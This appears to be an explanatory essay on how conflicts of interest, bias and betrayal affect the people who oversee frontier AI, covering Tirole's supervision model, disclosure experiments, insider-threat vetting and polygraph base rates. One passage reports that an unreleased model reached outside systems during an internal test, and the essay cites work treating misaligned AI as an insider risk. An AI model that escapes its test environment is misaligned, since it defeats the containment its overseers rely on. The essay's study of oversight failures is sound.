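# Vetting and incentives for the people who oversee powerful AI

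## Who oversees frontier AI, and how can their motives go wrong?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general AI models. These models can write software, hold a conversation and work through long tasks on a computer with little help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways they can do harm into deliberate misuse (for a cyberattack, say), unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction.

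An overseer is anyone whose job is to find, judge or stop such dangers, inside or outside the company. The public relies heavily on overseers because it cannot check for itself. Many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and interpreting them takes an expert.

So overseers' motives matter. One overseer may own shares in the developer, another may hope to work there, and a third may answer to a politician who has praised its products. Each has a conflict of interest, which is a stake or tie that gives an overseer a reason to judge differently from how the task requires, whether or not it changes the judgement.

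### The overseers and their powers

Internal safety teams have the most direct access to the evidence. They test a model before release, write up what it can do and propose safeguards, but they mostly advise others who make the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group also assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

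Security staff control who and what can reach the company's systems. They set permissions, guard the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could run elsewhere) and maintain sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments for risky tests. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened these controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A security engineer with no say over a release may still have enough access to do more damage than the people who decide on it.

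Directors can overrule or replace the company's managers, but most of the information they depend on comes from those managers. Some companies give another body a way to get information that doesn't come only from management. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trustees can also approve or reject the reviewers the company selects, and the company must brief the trustees regularly.

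Outside evaluators work for separate organisations and test models or examine a company's safety practices. They have no power to stop anything, so their influence comes from what they publish or pass to a board or a regulator. Their difficulty is getting access to non-public information, which developers usually grant under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. More outside evaluation is planned. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

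Government officials have the widest range of powers, from running tests to taking a product off the market. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (The News International, 2026). It ended when the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government's own testing centre is much weaker, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

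### A model with three parties

Economists have a standard way to think about overseers who can be rewarded by the people they oversee. It comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. The paper describes an organisation with a principal, an agent and a supervisor. The principal wants work done but cannot watch it. The agent does the work and knows things about it that the principal does not. The supervisor watches on the principal's behalf and sometimes learns what the agent knows.

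In Tirole's setting, the hidden fact is how productive the agent is. A worker with an easy job can pass off a little effort as a full day's work if nobody reports that the job was easy. For frontier AI, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent, the overseer is the supervisor, and the hidden fact is whether a model is dangerous.

The overseer looks for proof of danger and may not find any. Tirole assumes that the overseer can hide proof but cannot forge it. An overseer who finds proof can therefore always claim to have found nothing, and the principal cannot tell that lie from an honest report.

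Suppose that a report of danger would cost the developer an amount *L*, through delay and repairs. The developer would then pay up to *L* for silence. Let *r* stand for everything the overseer would lose by keeping quiet: a reward for reporting, professional standing, a clear conscience, freedom from the fear of prosecution. If *L* is larger than *r*, some price suits them both. Later versions of the model add a friction. A developer can seldom hand over cash, and has to offer a renewed contract or a job in two years' time, so of every dollar it spends on the favour only a share *k* is worth anything to the overseer. A deal is then possible when

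*kL* > *r*

Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million, and a tenth of each dollar it spends on influencing an overseer actually benefits the overseer. The overseer then needs reasons to speak up that are worth at least $10 million to them. The developer doesn't have to offer an explicit deal, because an evaluator who knows that difficult evaluators don't get second contracts can infer that being lenient will help them get rehired.

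In Tirole's model, the principal does best to set rewards so that no bribe is worth paying, and bears the cost of doing so. If the principal fails, collusion between supervisor and agent can considerably reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information passed up the organisation. The lost effort deserves as much attention as the false reporting. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to look. For example, an AI evaluator who agrees to leave a test out of the plan has no result to conceal afterwards. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, which may not be true of testing frontier models.

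Tirole's model fits frontier AI badly in two ways. First, it assumes that the principal writes the supervisor's contract, but here the principal is the public, which writes almost none of the relevant contracts. Developers employ their safety and security staff and usually pay their outside evaluators, so the party that benefits from a low *r* has a lot of influence over it. Second, the model relies on proof, while evidence of danger in an AI system tends to be a matter of degree, such as a success rate on a test that experts can fairly criticise. An overseer who can argue that a finding is weak has no need to hide it, and may make that argument in good faith.

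### Commercial, political and personal motives

Commercial motives come from the money a developer makes or spends. A safety researcher who holds equity (shares, options or similar claims on the company's value) gains if a launch succeeds. An outside evaluator with one large client has a similar interest. A month before the contract is up for renewal, that client might ask the evaluator to move a worrying result from the summary to an appendix, which is a small request that still keeps the result in the report.

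Political motives come from loyalty to a government, party or policy, or from fear of one. For example, officials at the US testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. One director lost the post within days of getting it in April 2026, and the next resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Critics worry that somebody could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. No case of an official shading a result has come to light,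 but the officials do have a reason to wonder how their results will be received.

The most common personal motive is career, since the executives who receive a safety team's advice often decide its members' promotions as well. Friendship can bias a reviewer as money can, for example when they have to judge a model on which a close friend has spent a year. Ideology may lead an overseer who thinks it vital to beat a rival country to approve a dangerous model, or one who thinks nobody should build such models to exaggerate what a test found. An overseer with a grievance has a reason to hurt the company, for instance by leaking the weights after a missed promotion. Overseers can also be coerced through blackmail or threats, including threats to relatives abroad.

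The categories overlap: a job offer from a developer is both commercial and personal. They are worth separating because a rule that addresses one source of pressure often leaves the others in place. For example, a ban on owning shares in a developer doesn't address the conflict of an auditor whose brother works on the training team.

### Biased judgement and betrayal

Any of these motives can lead to biased judgement, where an interest shifts an honest overseer's view without the overseer noticing, or to betrayal, where an overseer knowingly acts against the task for money, ideology or grievance, or under pressure. When coercion causes a failure, it is nearly always betrayal, because people know when someone is threatening them. Equity and friendship can lead to either.

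If a safety report wrongly rates a model as acceptable, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its author misjudged the danger or sold the conclusion. The two cases differ in what the author knows, and that determines which remedies can work.

Someone who betrays a task has something to hide, and hiding it leaves traces such as copied files, unexplained money or undeclared contacts. Governments look for these traces through insider-threat programmes, which screen and monitor people with authorised access and take reports about them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the people these programmes exist to catch. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, used his authorised access to pass counterintelligence to a foreign state. Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's city network, used his to lock the city out of parts of it.

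The official US definition of an insider threat is broader than these cases suggest. As Pistillo and colleagues note, it covers an insider who does harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes carelessness and mistakes, such as sending a secret file to the wrong address. Biased judgement is a separate problem. The biased overseer is honest and follows the rules, so neither a background check nor a monitoring system that looks for unusual downloads will detect the bias.

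Remedies for bias have the opposite gap, in that they don't stop spies. A company can forbid its evaluators to own its shares and require them to declare their family ties. These rules reduce the pressures on an honest evaluator's judgement, but a spy will lie on the declaration form.

### Four kinds of remedy

The remedies fall into four groups, each of which acts on some part of the bargain in Tirole's model. The groups differ in how they address the two failures.

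- Choose the people. Employers can check backgrounds, interview referees and keep checking after they hire. In the model they are looking for someone with a high *r*, who would need a great deal to stay silent, and who has no debts or secrets for others to exploit. This is mainly a defence against betrayal. It touches bias only if the employer also turns away candidates with a stake in the answer.
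- Limit what one person can do. A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive act, such as copying a model's weights. A developer who wants silence from two overseers with the same proof has to satisfy both, so the deal needs *kL* > 2*r*. The arithmetic fails if the two trust each other enough to bargain as a pair. Against bias, a second person helps only when that person's interests differ from the first one's.
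- Change what they gain or lose. Rewards for reporting, penalties for concealment and clawback (taking back pay when misconduct or loss comes to light) all raise *r*. Penalties frighten people who know that they are doing wrong, and a biased overseer does not know it. Taking away the stake itself, for example by barring overseers from holding equity, can reach bias too. Neither does much about someone who acts from conviction or under threat.
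- Change who appoints and pays. If a regulator or a common fund selects the evaluator, the developer has fewer favours to offer and *k* falls. The pull on an honest evaluator's judgement weakens as well. Whoever does the appointing then gains that influence, which is a poor bargain if the appointing body is under political pressure.

Most real proposals combine these. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for mandatory cooling-off periods before anyone moves between auditing and industry, in either direction, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Nearly all of these measures concern pay and appointment, so they would do little to detect an auditor whom a foreign intelligence service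 had recruited.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer has scheduled the release of a model. Its own rules require it to hold the model back if the model succeeds in at least 25 per cent of simulated break-ins to a computer network. The safety team runs the test 50 times, and the model succeeds 13 times, or 26 per cent.

Two of the 13 successes relied on a flaw in the simulation, and the head of the safety team has to decide whether they count. She could reasonably exclude them because a real network might not have the flaw, or keep them because real networks have flaws of their own. She holds equity in the company, and a rival launched a similar model last week. She excludes both runs, which leaves 11 successes in 48, or 23 per cent, and recommends release. She believes this is the right decision. If the same two runs had blocked a launch she expected to fail, she might have kept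 them in.

An official at a government testing centre has had the model for ten days, and his own team's figure is 27 per cent. His minister has just told the press that the model proves the country's lead in AI. The official marks the finding as preliminary and asks for another week of tests, which will end after the launch, but he isn't sure whether he is doing this out of caution or fear.

The release then goes to a committee of the board. One of its members has known the chief executive for twenty years. He reads the two-page summary, sees 23 per cent, and does not ask how many runs the team left out.

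A security engineer looks after the test records, including an overnight batch that the safety team has not yet opened. In that batch, the model had more time for each attempt and succeeded in 21 of 50 runs. Someone who stands to make money from a launch that week threatens to expose an old fraud by the engineer, who then deletes the batch. A thorough background check might have found the fraud, and requiring a second person for deletions would probably have saved the records. Requiring a second person for the two disputed runs might have helped less, because that person would have been a colleague from the safety team with the same shares and the same Thursday deadline.

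## Does a conflict of interest bend the judgement of honest people?

The head of the safety team who left out two awkward test runs believed she was right. If she was wrong, psychologists would call her mistake a self-serving bias, the tendency to reach the conclusion that suits one's own interest or side while sincerely trying to be fair. Experimenters have found it in students and professional accountants. Bonuses for accuracy don't remove it, and people underestimate it in themselves.

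A conflict of interest can bend people's judgement even when no money is at stake. In a 1954 experiment, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their two colleges and counted the fouls. Each college's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other college's students did (recounted in Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, *Creating Convergence*, 1997).

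### How the bias builds up

The bias starts with the search for evidence. People who hope for a particular answer think first of reasons in its favour, and those reasons then come to mind more easily than the reasons against. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, give the example of an auditor who has told a client that hiring her firm will help the business succeed. When she later has to judge whether the business will survive, her own sales pitch influences her without her noticing, so she can't correct for it.

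The standard of proof also shifts, because people tend to accept welcome results and check unwelcome ones. Each check may be proper, but together they bias the outcome. Imagine 20 AI models, ten dangerous and ten safe, and a test that is wrong one time in five. On average, it will clear two of the dangerous models and raise false alarms about two of the safe ones. Suppose the evaluator repeats the test only when it raises an alarm, and trusts the second result. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall from 2 to 0.4. But the second test also clears a fifth of the eight dangerous models that the first one caught. The number of dangerous models that get through therefore rises from 2 to 3.6, even though the evaluator has reported every result honestly.

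Small commitments then make the bias hard to reverse. People who notice that they have acted against their beliefs often change the beliefs, since they can't change what they did. An evaluator might let a developer shorten a test to meet a deadline. Objecting to the next shortened test would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong, so it is easier to decide that short tests are good enough. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call their theory of this gradual change "moral seduction". They use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

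### One case file, two opinions

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein tested the bias with several co-authors, using a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One participant played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. A judge had awarded $30,560 based on those pages. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the award and could earn a bonus for coming close.

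Across these experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged almost twice the drivers', according to Babcock and colleagues. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to fail to settle, which cost both sides money.

That link alone doesn't prove that bias causes deadlock, because stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to settle. A 1995 version of the experiment, which Autor (2006) describes in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, avoided this problem by varying only when participants learned which side they were on. Half learned it before reading the file, and the rest learned it after reading the file and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their sides before reading settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

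The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their side first. But the difference was substantially smaller, and a statistical comparison with the original result somewhat favoured there being no effect. They still count the replication as a success. Their data also suggest that the whole drop in settlements came from participants weighing each side's legal arguments in their own favour.

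Warning people about the bias didn't help. Participants who heard about it expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 MBA students, Babcock and colleagues found that the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The students also read in their instructions that judges often rule less favourably than people in their position expect, so listing weaknesses may not account for all of the improvement.

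### Paying people to be accurate

Bargainers may have reasons to sound confident, so Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested what people believed once they had no reason to take sides. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients a public valuation. Each adviser then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

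Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had affected their valuations, but not how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers also varied the pay. Some advisers got a flat $9, some got a share of their client's gain, and some depended on the client for further business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even advisers on the flat fee favoured their client in their valuations. In another experiment every adviser got a flat fee, and some never met their client. The two sides' valuations differed again, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

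The experiments suggest that working for someone can be enough to bias a judgement, so changing pay alone may not fix AI oversight. A safety researcher who gives up her shares still works for the developer. But the experiments don't show that money is harmless. Only 56 advisers took part across the three pay schemes, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the sums were a few dollars, whereas equity in a frontier developer can be worth more than a house.

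The participants in those experiments weren't professionals, but the team also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. The auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an investor.

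That is a modest gap, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. Still, the manipulation was only a line of text about an imaginary client, and the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Half of them worked out their own answer before judging the company's, but this made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already knew by then whom they were working for.

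### What sponsored drug trials add

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but their stakes are small. In medicine, researchers can study conflicts of interest where careers and money are at stake, because most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

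According to *Standardization of laparoscopic intraperitoneal onlay mesh repair for incisional hernia*, studies sponsored by the manufacturer of the drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that it worked (margin of error about 1.2 to 1.4). That figure is based on 25 of the 75 studies. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

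A correlation like this need not come from biased judgement. Companies know a lot about their own drugs and may pay mainly for trials of the ones that work, which would make sponsored trials succeed more often. A company can also get a good result from honest researchers by choosing what they test. For example, a new drug will look good beside a weak dose of an old one, however carefully the researchers measure both. *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests* lists the trial's design, the dose and the comparison treatment among the things a financial interest may influence.

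So the review is strong evidence that sponsorship and favourable findings go together, but much weaker evidence about how sponsorship affects researchers' judgement. For AI, the choice of tests may matter as much as the interpretation of the results, because a developer can get a favourable finding from an unbiased evaluator by steering the evaluator towards tests its model will pass.

### Does it help to declare the interest?

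Disclosure is the most popular remedy for conflicts of interest, partly because it doesn't require anyone to give up the interest. Brundage and colleagues want it for AI auditors, among other measures. Disclosure works only if readers judge how far the interest has shifted the advice and correct for it by about the right amount.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and earned more for a closer guess. Advisers could study the jar and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters either did not disclose the latter incentive or printed it in bold type under the advice. Advisers also made their own private estimates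 and earned a bonus for accuracy.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in his doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
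| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the estimators marked it down by only about $2.50 more. Individually, estimators who were warned were further from the truth than those who were not. Their average guess in the last column is close to the truth only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out others that were far too low.

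The researchers suggest two reasons the advice got worse. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they hear. They may also feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later developed these two ideas into a broader account of when disclosure backfires.

However, the top row of the table shows that the advisers' private estimates barely moved, so most of them must have known that they were overstating. Unlike the advisers in the company valuations, who fooled themselves, these advisers mainly misled someone else. The jar experiment is therefore better evidence of how disclosure affects deliberate exaggeration than of how it affects honest bias.

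A second experiment fixed some weaknesses of the first. It used house prices, which participants could estimate fairly well, and kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. Cain reports average advice of about $204,000 from advisers with no conflict, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed one and $255,000 from those who had to write out a disclosure by hand. The evidence that people were harmed by taking the advice is weaker than the evidence that the advice changed.

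Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When advisers would earn a reward if their partner picked the worse lottery, most recommended it. If these advisers kept quiet about the reward, 52 per cent of their partners took the worse lottery. If they disclosed it, 81 per cent did, even though the partners trusted the advice less. The partners didn't want to deprive the adviser of the reward or seem to accuse the adviser of bias. In a further experiment, 84 per cent followed the advice when the adviser made the disclosure in person, but only 52 per cent did when the information came from a third party.

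Even a well-designed disclosure may achieve little if readers have no alternative. In a study of more than 1,900 patients, Sah and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital, sent some of them a letter about their doctor's industry payments before their appointment. Afterwards, 57 per cent of those who were sent the letter knew about the payments, but as a group they trusted their doctor no less than other patients did and cancelled no more appointments. Finding a new doctor is hard when you are ill. A member of the public who doubts a safety report on a new AI model is in a similar position, because few other people have had the access needed to write one.

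### Norms, reputation and expertise

Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice. In a series of experiments, some with working doctors and financial advisers, Sah found that the effect depends on what people think the job demands (*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, 2019). Non-experts who played financial advisers tended to give worse advice after disclosing, apparently because they thought self-interest was normal in finance. Non-experts who played medical advisers tended to give better advice, as did the real professionals, whose training often puts the client first.

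Reputation can have a similar effect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss two experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. People could see how an adviser's earlier advice had turned out in one experiment, and could punish bad advice in the other. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these studies knew the true range of values and often went outside it, so the listener could catch a plain lie. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug in a doubtful case is much harder to catch, and probably believes in the prescription. Cain and Banker make the same objection to some of Sah's experiments.

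Cain is defending his own earlier findings here, and many of his advisers knowingly overstated as well. But the objection is good, because reputation disciplines advisers only if somebody eventually finds out who was wrong. It also matters whose good opinion the adviser needs. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That works when the client wants the truth, but an AI evaluator's client is usually the developer, who might prefer a gentler evaluator.

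A sense of professionalism is an unreliable safeguard too. Sah, a former doctor, recalls that she and her colleagues accepted gifts from drug companies and were sure that their professionalism would protect them from influence. In *Deep Professionalism* (2024), she cites research in which a strong sense of professionalism was associated with more unethical behaviour.

Another defence of conflicted experts is that their ties and their knowledge come from the same place. The people who understand a frontier model best are often those who helped to build it, and excluding everyone with a connection could leave the judging to people who miss things. That is a real drawback, but expertise also brings its own commitments. When researchers asked specialists what they would want if they had early prostate cancer, 79 per cent of surgeons chose surgery and 92 per cent of radiation specialists chose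 radiation. They had no fee to gain from their own treatment, so greed can't explain the answers, and each group may simply believe in the treatment it knows.

### From coin jars to AI models

None of these experiments tested people who judge AI systems, so they don't show how biased such people are. But the conditions of the work are a cause for concern, because the evidence is plentiful and often ambiguous, as with the two disputed runs. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in bargaining experiments that more complex background information made people's judgements more self-serving (*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*).

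Poor feedback also makes the bias hard to correct. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even experienced litigators learn to correct it, because it would take many disappointing verdicts to persuade them that the fault was theirs and not the judge's. An AI evaluator may never find out whether she was right. If a model that she cleared causes no visible harm for a year, she might have been right or lucky. If she blocks a release, nobody learns what would have happened. An evaluator whose funding or reputation depends on finding dangers could just as sincerely overestimate them.

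The experiments suggest some easy precautions. Before the test, the safety team could write down which flaws in the simulation would disqualify a run. It could ask somebody who doesn't know the 25 per cent threshold to rule on disputed runs. Whoever recommends release could be required to list the best reasons against it first. If the company also wants its overseers to declare their interests, somebody else should pass the declarations to the board before it receives the recommendation, and the board should be able to ask for a second opinion.

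It also matters who reviews the declarations. Bruton and Sacco ran an experiment on the people who review scientists' declared interests, and found that the reviewers' own interests, or those of their institution, tended to influence their assessments. If a developer asks its own managers to decide whether a colleague's shares are a problem, those managers probably own the same shares and so have the same conflict of interest.

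## Can vetting find the people who should not be trusted?

A spy will lie on a declaration of interests, so employers with something to protect also check people themselves. Governments have done this vetting for decades, mainly to keep out spies.

The evidence behind vetting is thin. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe personnel security as less mature than cyber security and say that many of its practices have a limited basis in research. Betrayal is hard to study because it is rare and because companies that catch an insider often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

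### How an insider-threat programme works

An insider-threat programme starts before hiring. An ordinary employer confirms a candidate's identity, calls former managers and searches criminal records. A candidate for a US security clearance also fills in a long form about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers, and for the highest clearances they interview people who know the candidate.

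An official called an adjudicator then weighs the file against 13 guidelines, last revised in 2017. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and preference for another country. Others cover debt, alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour and crime, both because a foreign intelligence service could exploit such problems and because they may show poor judgement. The rest deal with psychological conditions, honesty, outside activities, and how the person has handled secrets and used computer systems.

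Few facts disqualify anyone automatically. The adjudicator considers how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and what the candidate has done about it. Someone who fell into debt during an illness and is paying it off may pass, while someone who hid a smaller debt may not. If doubt remains, the adjudicator is supposed to reject the candidate.

Under the older US system, a person with a top-secret clearance could go five years or more without another background check. Continuous vetting automatically searches criminal, financial and public records, so the security office learns of an arrest or a sudden large debt soon afterward. Pistillo and colleagues count continuous vetting among the established measures against human insiders, along with monitoring activity on classified networks.

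Monitoring software records who opens which files and looks for unusual activity. An engineer who copies 3,000 documents at two in the morning will probably set off an alert, though she may just be trying to meet a deadline. Personnel records can help analysts decide which alerts to check first, according to *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), a forum post that reviews research on the subject. For example, they might look more closely at the file access of someone whose work has recently got worse.

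Colleagues notice things that logs don't record, such as heavy drinking or a new car that seems too expensive for someone's salary. But many people see reporting a colleague as a betrayal. The forum post recommends that reports lead mostly to help for the colleague, so that catching a malicious insider is a rare side effect.

The US military combines all of this in its Personnel Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons. Before candidates start, a certifying official interviews them and reviews their security files, medical records and work history. From then on, members have to report their own problems and any worrying changes in each other. The official can take someone off nuclear duty the same day and restore them once the problem has passed. Even in this program, people protect their friends. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom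 Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it.

### The path to a harmful act

Checks at hiring are not enough. Some insiders arrive planning to betray their employer, but Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders developed their harmful intentions after joining. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) offers an account of how such intentions develop.

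Their path begins with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills, risky personal contacts or a history of breaking rules. They then come under stress, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion, and start to behave in ways that worry others. The employer's response can stop this progression or speed it up, and a harmful act may follow.

An engineer who nurses grudges might lose a promotion, then begin to quarrel with his manager and open files he doesn't need. The company could limit his access while somebody he trusts talks to him about the promotion. It could also ignore him, or humiliate him in a meeting without limiting his access. Shaw and Sellers treat a poor response by the employer as part of the path. This makes their account more useful than a list of bad character traits, because an employer can decide how to handle a grievance even though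 it can't change a person's past.

However, the path describes people who have already done harm. Many employees have a difficult personality, a divorce and an argument with the boss, and never harm anyone. An employer using the path to predict harm would need to know how many such people there are.

### Five betrayers among 5,000 staff

Suppose a frontier developer has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would betray it. The base rate, or the share of staff who would betray it, is one in a thousand. The company's test catches 80 per cent of betrayers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else.

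The test catches 4 of the 5 betrayers. It also flags a tenth of the 4,995 others, or about 500 people. The security team now has a list of about 504 names, and 4 of them are the right ones. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of betrayers the test catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then the share of the list that is guilty is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999) ≈ 0.8 per cent

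Catching the fifth betrayer would hardly change this, because nearly everyone on the list is innocent. For half the list to be guilty, the test could flag only about 4 innocent people in the whole company. That is a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which no test of character comes close to achieving.

A pass doesn't prove that someone can be trusted either. About 4,496 people pass, including one betrayer. The chance that any one of them is a betrayer is about 1 in 4,500, down from 1 in 1,000 before vetting, but a single betrayer may be enough to cause the loss of a model's weights.

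The usual reply is that a flag should lead to an inquiry rather than dismissal. If an analyst can check each person's recent file access in half an hour, the whole list takes about 250 hours, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would cut the list to about 53 names, probably including 3 of the 4 betrayers. In practice the errors overlap, because debts that trigger one test will often trigger the other.

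Testing fewer people also helps. If 200 of the staff can reach the weights and 2 of the betrayers are among them, perhaps because spies recruit people with access, testing only those 200 flags about 21 people, of whom one or two are guilty. The improvement comes entirely from the higher share of betrayers in the group tested, so it depends on the company knowing where betrayers are likely to be.

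### The polygraph

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. US intelligence agencies use it on applicants and staff. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by the US National Research Council, works through the same base-rate problem for 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

The authors assumed a test that would rank a random spy as more deceptive than a random innocent employee 90 per cent of the time. They considered that generous for screening. An examiner can still choose how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails, so they worked out the results for two settings:

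| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch 80 per cent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient, to spare innocent staff | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The strict setting flags 1,606 people to find 8 of the 10 spies. The lenient setting flags few enough people to investigate, but it misses 8 of the 10 spies.

Most of the polygraph research covered an easier task than screening, in which an examiner asks about a known event such as a theft. In those studies, the polygraph did much better than chance, though far from perfectly, with people who hadn't been trained to beat it. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what, if anything, the person has done. The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening their staff.

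Defenders of the polygraph point out that it works partly through fear. Some people confess during the test, and others may never apply. The council accepted that this could be useful, but the fear lasts only while people believe the machine can detect lies, and an agency that also believes this may stop checking anyone who passes.

### Three people whom screening missed

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, after he had begun selling secrets to the Soviet Union. He started in April 1985, when he had worked for the agency for more than twenty years and was short of money during a divorce. At least ten of the agents he exposed were executed. He later said that his Soviet handlers had given him no special training for the tests, only advice to sleep well and stay calm.

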